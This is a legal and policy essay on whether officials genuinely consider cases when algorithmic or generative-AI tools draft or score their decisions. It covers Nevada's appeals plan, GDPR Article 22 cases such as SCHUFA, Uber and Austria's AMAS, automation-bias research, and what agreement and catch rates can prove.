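Nevada's state employment department planned to use generative AI to draft the reasoning in appeals over unemployment benefits. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) describes the plan, based on press reports. A tool built on a Google service would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then write a recommendation, with its own analysis, on whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign it if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The department expected the time for a ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes.

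A referee who read as fast as the trial judge in Chetcuti could get through about 11 pages in five minutes. That might be enough if she had conducted the hearing and remembered it, because she would be checking the draft against what she knew. A referee new to the case could check whether the draft made sense but could hardly check it against a transcript, yet her ruling would also discuss the evidence.

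Nevada claimants might also find errors hard to correct on appeal. Experts whom Pasquale cites warned that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If the draft wrongly states that a claimant admitted walking out of her job, and the referee signs it, the court may have to treat the admission as the referee's finding. Courts defer to such findings because the referee has weighed the evidence. Pasquale also mentions that staff of two federal judges used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and referred to people who did not appear in the case.

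He believes that officials should have a duty to think that they cannot delegate, and that a person should have to state the reasons for most decisions, except in simple matters with little at stake, such as a fishing licence. He relies on the Australian judgments in Tickner, including Justice Kiefel's objection to summaries, which McQueen has since weakened. The rest of his argument still holds, because even in McQueen the minister read the reasons before signing them.

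Pasquale notes that American courts emphasise explanation where Australian courts emphasise consideration, and that American law has no rule against fettering discretion. An American agency must "articulate a satisfactory explanation" for what it does. Pasquale suggests that "articulate" implies thought, but a court could easily decide that an agency has articulated whatever explanation it issues. Language models are very good at producing satisfactory explanations, so generated reasons may harm American claimants more than Australian ones.

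In the American litigation over cancelled humanities grants, the acting chair's message conceding the decision to DOGE revealed who had really made it. A court that looked only at the government's rationales for the cancellations would have asked whether they were good, not who had made the decision. A caseworker working alone with a recommendation tool usually sends no such message, because she has nobody to argue with. The nearest equivalent is whatever the computer system recorded while she worked.

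### Logs, drafts and disclosure

If good reasons no longer show that an official considered a case, a court needs some record of how she reached them. The simplest is a log of which documents she opened and for how long, although it would reveal only officials who do not open the documents. IRCC says that Chinook stores no client information because the department does not want to create a new database of personal data. That is a fair reason not to keep copies of applications in a spreadsheet, but a log could record that an officer opened document 14 at 10:32 without copying anything from it.

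A department could also keep the software's first draft and compare it with the text the official signed. If she corrected a date, removed a weak argument and added a point from the applicant's letter, she clearly read the draft and at least part of the file. Unchanged drafts prove less, as Folau found when he relied on fifteen months of them. But if an unchanged draft contains an invented job, that is very strong evidence that nobody checked.

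Officials object that records like these expose their thinking. Canadian law generally shields a decision-maker's internal deliberations unless there is some reason to suspect unlawfulness, and Battista thought that judicial review would become unworkable if courts received every note an official made while deciding. The objection is a good one for working notes, in which an officer may try out an idea and drop it, but it does not apply to a draft that software wrote before the officer had formed any view, because the draft contains none of her thoughts. Her edits reveal something about her thinking, but much less than cross-examination would.

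Disclosure to the applicant is less burdensome than either. Since 2025 the department has sent officers' decision notes with refusal letters, according to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025). Mehrara's file contained a note that Chinook had assisted, and Adé's letter mentioned generative AI. Applicants who see such a notice can ask about the tool, but the bare mention of Chinook did little for Mehrara's fettering claim. She would have learned more from a statement of what the tool had produced, such as a summary, a warning or the text of the reasons, and whether the officer had changed it.

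One proposal is to check whether officials are thinking about their decisions. Pasquale discusses "thoughtfulness audits", an idea from the law professor Adam Samaha, who had doubts about it. An auditor would need a definition of rubber-stamping and a way to verify it, even random audits cost money, and the courts that complain about rubber-stamping often have no power to set up audits. Samaha also argues that rubber-stamping is sometimes a sensible response to overwork. Requiring officials to write their own reasons would cost even more, because Nevada would lose most of the time saved by cutting the task from three hours to five minutes.

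Cost is a weaker objection to keeping records than to handing them over. A few pages of text per decision take up very little storage, but disclosure requires lawyers' time, which is expensive. If every applicant could demand the full log and all the drafts, the government would have to prepare more than a hundred bundles each working day at the 2025 filing rate. A department could keep everything for a fixed period and release it only where the applicant points to something specific, such as a fact in the reasons that is not in her file. The commentary on Mehrara suggests that people who want to know how officials use these tools should rely on access-to-information requests and new legislation instead of judicial review. Legislation could require departments to keep the records, but an access request cannot retrieve records that a department has already deleted.

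Mehrara gives applicants one way to make deletion risky for the department. The applicant's lawyers never asked the court to order production of the Chinook material because they knew none survived, but Battista thought they should have asked anyway. He said that if a request produces nothing, the court should consider the missing records when it decides whether the decision to refuse the application was justified and transparent. A department that had deleted relevant records might then find its decision harder to defend. Whether any judge will go that far probably depends on the first case in which the box for risk indicators contains something other than "N/A".

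## Meaningful human involvement in European and British data law

Applicants in Europe can also challenge rubber-stamping under data protection law, where the issue is how much a person really contributed to the decision. This law covers banks and taxi apps as well as ministries, and it applies whether or not a statute gave anyone discretion. The central provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

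### The word "solely"

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and their consent is unlikely to be freely given, so the office will usually need a law that authorises such decisions.

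In guidelines first adopted in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities, acting together as the Article 29 Working Party, said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". They rejected the literal reading, under which the office could avoid the rule by paying someone to press "accept". A person who routinely applies an automated profile without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Lord Sales's suggestion to British government lawyers follows this wording closely.

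An official who needs a supervisor's permission to depart from the tool lacks authority. If she doesn't know what a score of 31 out of 100 measures, she lacks competence, and if the score is all she sees, she lacks information. The guidelines do not list time separately, but an official cannot consider all the relevant data without enough time.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

A lender turned down a German woman, known in court as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some data that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her her credit score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

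If that was right, OQ had nobody to ask how the score worked, because the lender that made the decision did not know and SCHUFA, which did know, had not made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculation, and that SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. It also affected people significantly, because the German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The calculation was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. The judges thought organisations could circumvent Article 22 if courts treated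 the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision.

The judgment treats the producer of the score, rather than the bank, as making the decision. No person takes part in calculating a score, so the requirement that the decision be "solely" automated is met. The loan officer's conduct matters only as evidence of how much influence the score has. A bank could assign three managers to every application, and the score would still be a decision if they relied on it heavily enough. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders' behaviour. The same score could presumably be a decision when used by a bank but only information when used by a landlord who relies on it less.

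The CJEU did not say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score, or how a court should measure it. Refusal in "almost all cases" was enough, but a high refusal rate does not by itself show that the score caused the refusals. A bank that looked only at payslips might refuse 95 out of 100 low-scoring applicants anyway, because people with low scores often have low incomes. The CJEU could avoid this problem because the German court had already assumed in its question that the lender drew strongly on the score. A national court that has to establish this for itself will face the same difficulty as a judge who has to interpret an official's long run of agreement with a tool.

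### Uber's fraud reviewers

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to assess the role of human reviewers in Uber's decisions to shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that the drivers lost a significant part of their income. They argued that software had made the decisions without meaningful human intervention. Uber replied that the software only flagged suspicious activity and that a specialist team investigated before anyone lost an account, which a lower court had accepted in 2021.

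According to *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, the Court of Appeal found that Uber's decisions about the drivers were based solely on automated processing. Uber had not persuaded the judges that its staff's role was much more than symbolic. It had not explained the reviewers' qualifications, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person.

The lack of conversations with drivers is weak evidence on its own, since a reviewer can investigate carefully on paper. It matters more in a fraud case, where the driver may be the only person who can explain an odd pattern of trips. But Uber lost mainly because its account of its own staff had gaps. An Australian court would have wanted something like the Brisbane timeline from the drivers before it held Uber's silence against the company. The Amsterdam judges expected Uber to provide the explanation, since it knew who had reviewed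 each flag and what they had looked at.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal also refused to let Uber withhold relevant explanations as trade secrets, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber did not comply, and that October a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance.

### Austria's scoring of jobseekers

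A longer dispute in Austria concerned a tool that never came into full use. In 2016 the public employment service began developing AMAS to estimate a jobseeker's chance of working a certain number of days within a set period. It used data such as age, gender, education, health impairments and caring duties, but did not take into account motivation, debt, addiction or housing. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the low group kept access to 90–95% of the support measures but not to expensive specialised training.

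Advisers had the final say on which group a person belonged to. The service instructed them in its guidelines to discuss the score with the jobseeker and record any disagreement, and trained them not to accept the score without question. The service planned to make AMAS compulsory for advisers from 1 January 2021, but in August 2020 the data protection authority banned it from that date unless the service could point to a proper legal basis. The authority objected that the guidelines were internal, so nobody outside the service could enforce them. It later argued in court that shorter interviews would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely.

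The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It interpreted Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and it treated whether advisers would follow the guidelines as outside the case.

The data protection authority appealed to Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), which waited for the SCHUFA judgment and set aside the lower court's ruling two weeks later. The judges wrote that the advisers' final say did not settle the matter, because the lender in SCHUFA also had the final say. Guidelines and training might show that advisers did not rely on AMAS alone, but the score could still have determined the outcome. The lower court had not established which other factors advisers weighed or how much those factors counted, so it had to hear the case again.

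The Austrian judges took SCHUFA further than the CJEU had needed to. The CJEU had referred to the risk of circumvention where three parties are involved, but the employment service both calculated the score and used it. The judges would not let a possibly "purely formal" separation between calculating and deciding change the result. Their reasoning would cover a ministry that builds a risk score for its own caseworkers.

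On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court cleared AMAS again, this time with detailed findings. According to PPC Land, advisers interviewed every jobseeker before making an assessment. They could see an explanation of the score, ask a specialist in their office to check it, and correct it if they disagreed. The software could not overwrite their corrections. The service also monitored how often advisers changed scores, so that it could step in if some routinely accepted the result. The court called the advisers' involvement "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

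Most of this evidence describes how the service designed the process. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, but the court found "no indications" that these advisers would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions. That comes close to accepting guidelines and training as sufficient, which the higher court had said they were not. The court also distinguished SCHUFA because the advisers had real authority. But the bank in SCHUFA was also free to lend to anyone, and the CJEU had not asked whether its staff used that freedom.

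The monitoring was better evidence, because it could reveal an adviser who never changed a score. A pilot had been running since the end of 2018, so the service may once have had such figures. But VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had to delete all its AMAS data and that the project is over for good. Nobody can now test the safeguards the judges approved. Uber's reviewers really had handled the flags, but the company lost because it explained their work badly. The employment service won with a thorough description of a system it no longer had, and a cynical department might conclude from the two cases that it should concentrate on documentation.

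### Austria's law on automated decisions

Austria's legislators have since moved to use the exception for decisions that the law authorises. On 23 September 2026 the National Council, the lower house of parliament, voted to let authorities issue fully automated decisions. *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), from the Austrian press service OTS, reports that authorities would have to label these decisions as automated. A recipient could object within two weeks, which would cancel the decision and require a person to make a new one.

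Ministers would decide by regulation which subjects are suitable. According to OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), Alexander Pröll, the state secretary responsible, said only mass decisions such as similar grant applications would qualify, and individual building permits would not. The authority would have to run test phases and continuing checks, and be able to intervene at any time. Opposition members found the limits too vague. Markus Tschank of the right-wing FPÖ complained that the law authorises automated decisions in advance without clear limits.

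A system like this has one clear advantage over a rubber stamp: the recipient knows that no person has looked at her case and can insist that one does. This protects her only if she objects within two weeks and the official who then takes the case does more than reissue the machine's answer, which is not guaranteed.

### The British rule since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rule on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so Parliament has turned the regulators' interpretation into the statutory test. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of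 a person's characteristics. The Act does not otherwise define the phrase, but ministers may make regulations on what does and does not qualify.

The Act also reduced the consequences of failing the test. EU law forbids solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, whereas British law now generally allows them if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, still require either the person's explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest.

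The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, described meaningful review in AI guidance written before the Act. Reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh and interpret it, consider all the available input data as well as other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The requirement to consider other factors is demanding because a caseworker who only rechecks the data the tool used may repeat its mistake. The ICO has committed to revising its guidance on automated decisions to fit the Act.

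British courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after Britain left the EU. The new wording also fits the judgment poorly. It refers to human involvement "in the taking of the decision", which puts the focus on the official at the end of the process rather than on whoever produced the score. But a judge who has to consider the extent of profiling may well ask how far the score determined the decision, which is much the same as asking whether the official drew strongly on it.

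### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many tools for assessing benefit claims, asylum applications and visas. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

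The EU AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, particularly when a system recommends decisions. But a caseworker with sixty files can know about automation bias and still accept every recommendation, and a provider can build an override button that officials never use. Compliance with Article 14 would therefore be weak evidence of how an official decided a particular case.

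The Act exempts systems from the duty if they perform only a preparatory task for an assessment and do not profile people. An EU country that used software to summarise asylum interviews might argue that the summaries were only preparatory, but the CJEU rejected a similar argument about credit scores.

These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force that July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

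### Who has to prove what

In judicial review, an applicant who alleges a lack of genuine consideration has to prove it. But under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the basic principles on handling data, as the CJEU repeated in SCHUFA. That should help applicants, because the organisation holds the records, and it did help Uber's drivers.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In a case about a credit report, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) confirmed that this right applies only if there was an automated decision in the person's own case, and that the possibility of being affected is not enough. An applicant may therefore have to show that an official added nothing to the algorithm's recommendation before she can demand the information that would help her show it.

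Regulators have an easier task, because they can judge the whole process. The Austrian authority investigated AMAS on its own initiative and banned it before its compulsory use began. The CJEU has confirmed that the prohibition applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. Unlike an applicant in court, a regulator does not need to know which files the hardship caseworker left unread. It can conclude that the office's human review is not meaningful if the caseworker had too little time to read all sixty.

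The two kinds of failure also lead to different results. If a court finds that the official did not genuinely consider the case, it will normally set the refusal aside and order a new decision. A regulator can stop the processing or impose a fine, which protects future applicants but does not in itself give anyone a new decision.

### Passing one test and failing the other

An official can review cases carefully and still fail the European test. Suppose a thousand people apply for hardship payments in an EU country, and the tool gives 200 of them a score below 30. Caseworkers have 25 minutes for each file, read every letter and may override the score without asking anyone. They refuse 194 of the 200 and pay only the six whose letters mentioned something important that the tool had missed.

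A refused applicant could hardly show that the caseworker had failed to genuinely consider her case. The caseworker read and understood her letter, and gave the score a great deal of weight, as the caseworker was entitled to do. Yet a low score led to refusal in 97% of cases, so a court that followed SCHUFA might well hold that the score was itself an automated decision. Unless a law authorised such decisions, all 200 scores would then be unlawful, including those of the six people who were paid.

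The department could defend itself by showing that the score had little influence. It could hide the score from caseworkers for another 200 applicants who scored below 30. If they refused 190, the score would have made very little difference. If they refused only 120, the score would seem to account for about 74 of the original refusals, and the department would struggle to deny that its caseworkers drew strongly on it.

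The opposite result is also possible. Suppose a tired caseworker in the same well-run office misses the second page of a letter, which explains that the applicant's son depends on a ventilator. She barely looks at the score and refuses the payment for her own reasons. She had the authority, competence, information and time to decide properly, so a regulator who looked at the process would find her involvement meaningful. The applicant could point to the guidelines, under which a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, but one oversight does not make a person's decision an automated one. The applicant's better claim is that the caseworker failed to consider a material fact.

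Accepting sixty proposals unread fails both tests, but the consequences in Britain are now very different. Data law would generally permit the decisions if the department told applicants about the automation and offered them human intervention. If the tool had used the fact about the ventilator, that family's decision would need a stronger legal basis because it would involve health data. Meeting these conditions would not make any of the sixty decisions lawful under administrative law, because the Act the caseworker works under still gives the decision to her.

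## How often officials defer, and what an agreement rate shows

Judges who must decide whether an official relied too heavily on software usually know little about how people behave when using it. Psychologists have studied this for decades, and their experiments show that people, including experts, often follow a machine's wrong advice. A few governments have figures on how often officials override their tools, but these are harder to interpret, because an official who agrees with her tool 98% of the time may be checking its work well or not at all.

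### Following a machine into error

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, uses a definition by Mosier and colleagues under which this bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the system did not detect it, and an error of commission when she follows the system's wrong advice.

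The caseworker makes an error of omission if the hardship tool's summary leaves out the ventilator and she never opens the letter. She makes an error of commission if she has the letter on her screen but refuses the payment because the tool proposed refusing it.

Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced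 radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The inexperienced radiologists rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, and reached the right answer on only about a fifth of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. A hospital that counted only how often they disagreed with the machine might have concluded they were checking its suggestions. The review cautions against applying these percentages directly to practice, and few offices would keep a tool wrong 30% of the time. Other studies have found less deference. *Black Box Warning* cites one in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of a machine's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

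Language models can have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a recent model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. Fluent text might be more persuasive than a bare score, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. The size of the effect on asylum caseworkers also remains uncertain, because working from a summary with a queue of cases waiting is different from considering one difficult diagnosis.

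### Trust, workload and the difficulty of checking

A reliable tool can make its users less careful. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. If the hardship tool is wrong in one file out of fifty, the caseworker sees about one bad recommendation a day, possibly near the end of her shift.

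*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who use an algorithm, cites work by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms when they had to decide quickly. It also cites a finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that people tend to rely too much on an algorithm when their own insights are more valuable, and too little when those insights are less valuable.

Complex tasks may also increase over-reliance, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a study of a child-welfare hotline. They add that most research on automation bias involves diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, as a pilot might by checking another instrument. With a forecast, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date, nobody can know the answer yet, and researchers have more often found the opposite problem, algorithm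 aversion. People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes may ignore it even when it still predicts better than they do.

Experts can be especially dismissive of advice. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises an experiment by Logg, Minson and Moore in which 70 national security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than 301 laypeople did. The professionals heavily discounted any advice. Officials' work includes both diagnosis, such as deciding whether a marriage is genuine, and forecasting, such as judging whether an offender will reoffend. A court should therefore be wary of an expert witness who cites studies of pilots to explain a parole board's conduct.

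*Check the box!* reports that people in flight simulations showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In another simulation, people who were told about the bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than those who received no such instruction. This gives some support to the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias, although pilots in a simulator don't have an official's caseload. Two-person crews, however, were just as susceptible as people working alone. A department that adds a second signature may gain little if the second official sees the same recommendation.

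Software can also change a decision by changing how much weight an official gives to the facts. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites laboratory work on risk assessments by Green and Chen, who found that seeing a risk score can change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations. A judge who sees a defendant's score might still read about his job and children but give them less weight. That would be hard to challenge in an English court, because judges there leave questions of weight to the official.

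### Three Dutch experiments

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for the same bias in public administration in three experiments with 2,854 people in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

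The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. It produced the same result, but participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. Whether the prediction came from software or a person made no significant difference.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not favour the algorithm either, but they showed no selective adherence. The researchers suggested that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the participants in the second experiment, or the second result may have been a fluke.

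These findings seem to conflict with a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, who examined 74 papers, with a focus on health care, and concluded that people over-rely on automated advice. Much of the difference arises because the Dutch experiments compared advice from software with the same advice from a person, whereas many of the older studies compared people who had a machine's advice with people who had none. A participant who would follow bad advice from any source would therefore show automation bias only in the older design.

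The older comparison is more relevant to the law on rubber-stamping, because an official who adopts a recommendation without thinking has failed in her duty whether it came from software or from a colleague. In Lavender, the housing minister lost because he deferred to another person. The Dutch results are still useful to a government lawyer as evidence against the argument that software influences officials more than human advisers do.

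Selective adherence would be worse for applicants than uniform deference. A caseworker who accepts every recommendation at least leaves the tool's errors in place for everyone. If she checks refusals only for people she finds sympathetic, she corrects errors only for that group. Her overall agreement rate would not show this, so a department would have to break the rate down by group, as Albright did with the Kentucky bail decisions.

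### The Spanish 95%

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report domestic violence. Officers enter answers to a questionnaire, and the software produces a risk level, which they may raise. According to *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an audit by Eticas, a foundation that examines algorithms, officers left the level unchanged 95% of the time.

The 95% figure does not describe what Spanish police do now, because it predates the current system. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had only limited data. Spain's interior ministry introduced a new protocol in January 2025 through the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025*. The new system abolished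 the lowest risk level, "not appreciated", according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*.

Even in 2014, the agreement rate did not prove that officers trusted VioGén blindly, because the police had supplied the answers from which the software calculated the risk level. An officer might agree with the result because it reflected what she had just entered.

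It is also hard to say how many of the ratings were wrong. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes a report on Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk in 2022. The police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later a man they had held overnight killed her. The same report found that about 14% of women rated "low" risk reported further harm. If "low" means a risk of about that size, the rating was accurate for the group, and an officer who agreed with it had not necessarily missed anything. To show that the officer had, a lawyer would need to find something in the woman's own case that should have led the officer to raise the risk level.

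An officer can override the software without thinking about the case. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a woman who asked the Civil Guard for a protection order against her husband. The algorithm rated her risk as low, and the officers lowered it to "not appreciated" without making further inquiries. In September 2020 a Spanish court, the Audiencia Nacional, held the interior ministry responsible for the poor protection she had received. In a table of agreement rates, the officers' decision would count as an override and so appear to show human judgment.

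Officials can also have a high agreement rate with a tool they dislike. Poland used to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports an official evaluation in which 44% of job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. But the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. If clerks seldom changed a profile, the reason may have been the rules more than trust in the software.

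### An accidental test in Allegheny County

The best field evidence comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county introduced a scoring tool in August 2016 because staff decisions had been inconsistent. According to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff had previously declined to investigate 27% of the highest-risk cases but had investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. The county bought the tool to change some of these decisions, which required staff to defer to it sometimes.

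The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. It estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home and how likely the hotline is to receive another report about that child. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory screen-in" label, but staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

For a time, the software wrongly read some information about families as zero, so staff saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and her co-authors later calculated the score staff should have seen for each case and compared it with what staff decided. Staff investigated 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

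Staff were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right to do so, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others they visited.

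Before the tool existed, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have carried the mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for it. The tool seems to account for about 13 percentage points of that 71% agreement rate, since staff would have investigated most of those cases without it. An agreement rate therefore shows little about a tool's influence unless we also know how often officials made the same decisions before they had it.

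The conditions in Allegheny were unusually good for catching mistakes. Staff could hear the call and open the county's records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a follow-up study of the same hotline, found that senior staff consistently chose to investigate more often than their colleagues. They would therefore tend to agree with high scores more often than their colleagues did, and with low scores less often, whatever they thought of the software.

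The study counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the tool would have calculated from correct data. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a family, and staff may find that harder to notice because the records mislead them too. The data also end in December 2017. The county has since added a label for low-risk cases, and the screen now selects the default decision for both labels. The county's human services department says in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that supervisors override these defaults "regularly", but it gives no figure.

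### What 98% agreement can prove

A competent official and an accurate tool that work separately will not agree on every case. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong in 1% (0.1 × 0.1). With only two possible answers, they also agree when both are wrong, so their agreement rate is 82%.

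Suppose an official and an algorithmic tool each make ten errors in 100 cases and agree in 98 of them. Their errors can't be unrelated. They disagree only twice, once when the tool alone is wrong and once when the official alone is wrong. They make the other nine errors together, so the official catches only one of the tool's ten errors.

She and the tool could be making the same errors because they rely on the same files, so the 98% does not prove that she copies it. A forged payslip or a missing letter could lead both to the wrong answer. If most errors come from bad files, an official who never looked at the tool's answer would still make most of the same ones.

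The agreement rate is also a poor guide to how many errors an official catches. Suppose two officials each handle 1,000 hardship claims, and the tool's recommendation is wrong in 50 of each official's claims. Official X overrides 20 recommendations, five of them wrong. Official Y overrides 45, all of them wrong. Their agreement rates are close, at 98% and 95.5%, but their catch rates (the share of wrong recommendations each overrides) are 10% and 90%.

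| | Never overrides | Reviewer X | Reviewer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 0 | 5 | 45 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 98% | 95.5% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 50 | 60 | 5 |

X's and Y's agreement rates differ by only 2.5 percentage points, but X makes 60 wrong decisions and Y makes five. X also does worse than an official who accepts every recommendation, because she overrides 15 correct recommendations and only five wrong ones. She still has some ability to spot errors, since 20 random overrides would catch only one wrong recommendation on average.

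If Y had overridden 45 correct recommendations instead, her agreement rate would still be 95.5%, but her catch rate would be zero.

An agreement rate can still show the most errors an official could have caught, because she cannot correct more errors than she has overrides. X overrode the tool 20 times, so she could have corrected at most 20 of its 50 wrong recommendations, or 40%. A claimant who knew only X's agreement rate and the tool's error rate could prove that X had let at least 30 errors through. Likewise, if one in ten of VioGén's ratings had been wrong in 2014, officers who changed 5% could have corrected at most half of the errors. The minister in Folau agreed every time, so his catch rate would be zero, but only if someone first showed that some of what he accepted was wrong.

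The catch rate can also mislead if errors in one direction are easier to spot or more worrying to the official. De-Arteaga and her co-authors mention a study of Maryland, where human mistakes sometimes produced the wrong sentencing recommendation. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. Suppose 25 of the hardship tool's 50 errors are wrong grants and 25 are wrong refusals. A caseworker whose manager worries about fraud might catch every wrong grant and miss every wrong refusal. Her catch rate would be 50%, but every family the tool wrongly refused would still be turned away.

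Calculating a catch rate also requires finding the wrong recommendations. The department could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of accepted files again, without seeing the tool's answer. In a sample of 200 files per official, they would find about nine errors among X's files and one among Y's, which is enough to raise serious doubts about X. But if a proper decision takes 25 minutes, reviewing each official's sample would take about 83 hours.

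### Planting errors

A planted-error test takes less of the department's time. The department puts a file with a deliberately wrong recommendation into an official's queue without telling her which one it is, and records whether she overrides it. Dratsch and colleagues ran this kind of test with mammograms, and the fault in Allegheny County had a similar effect by accident.

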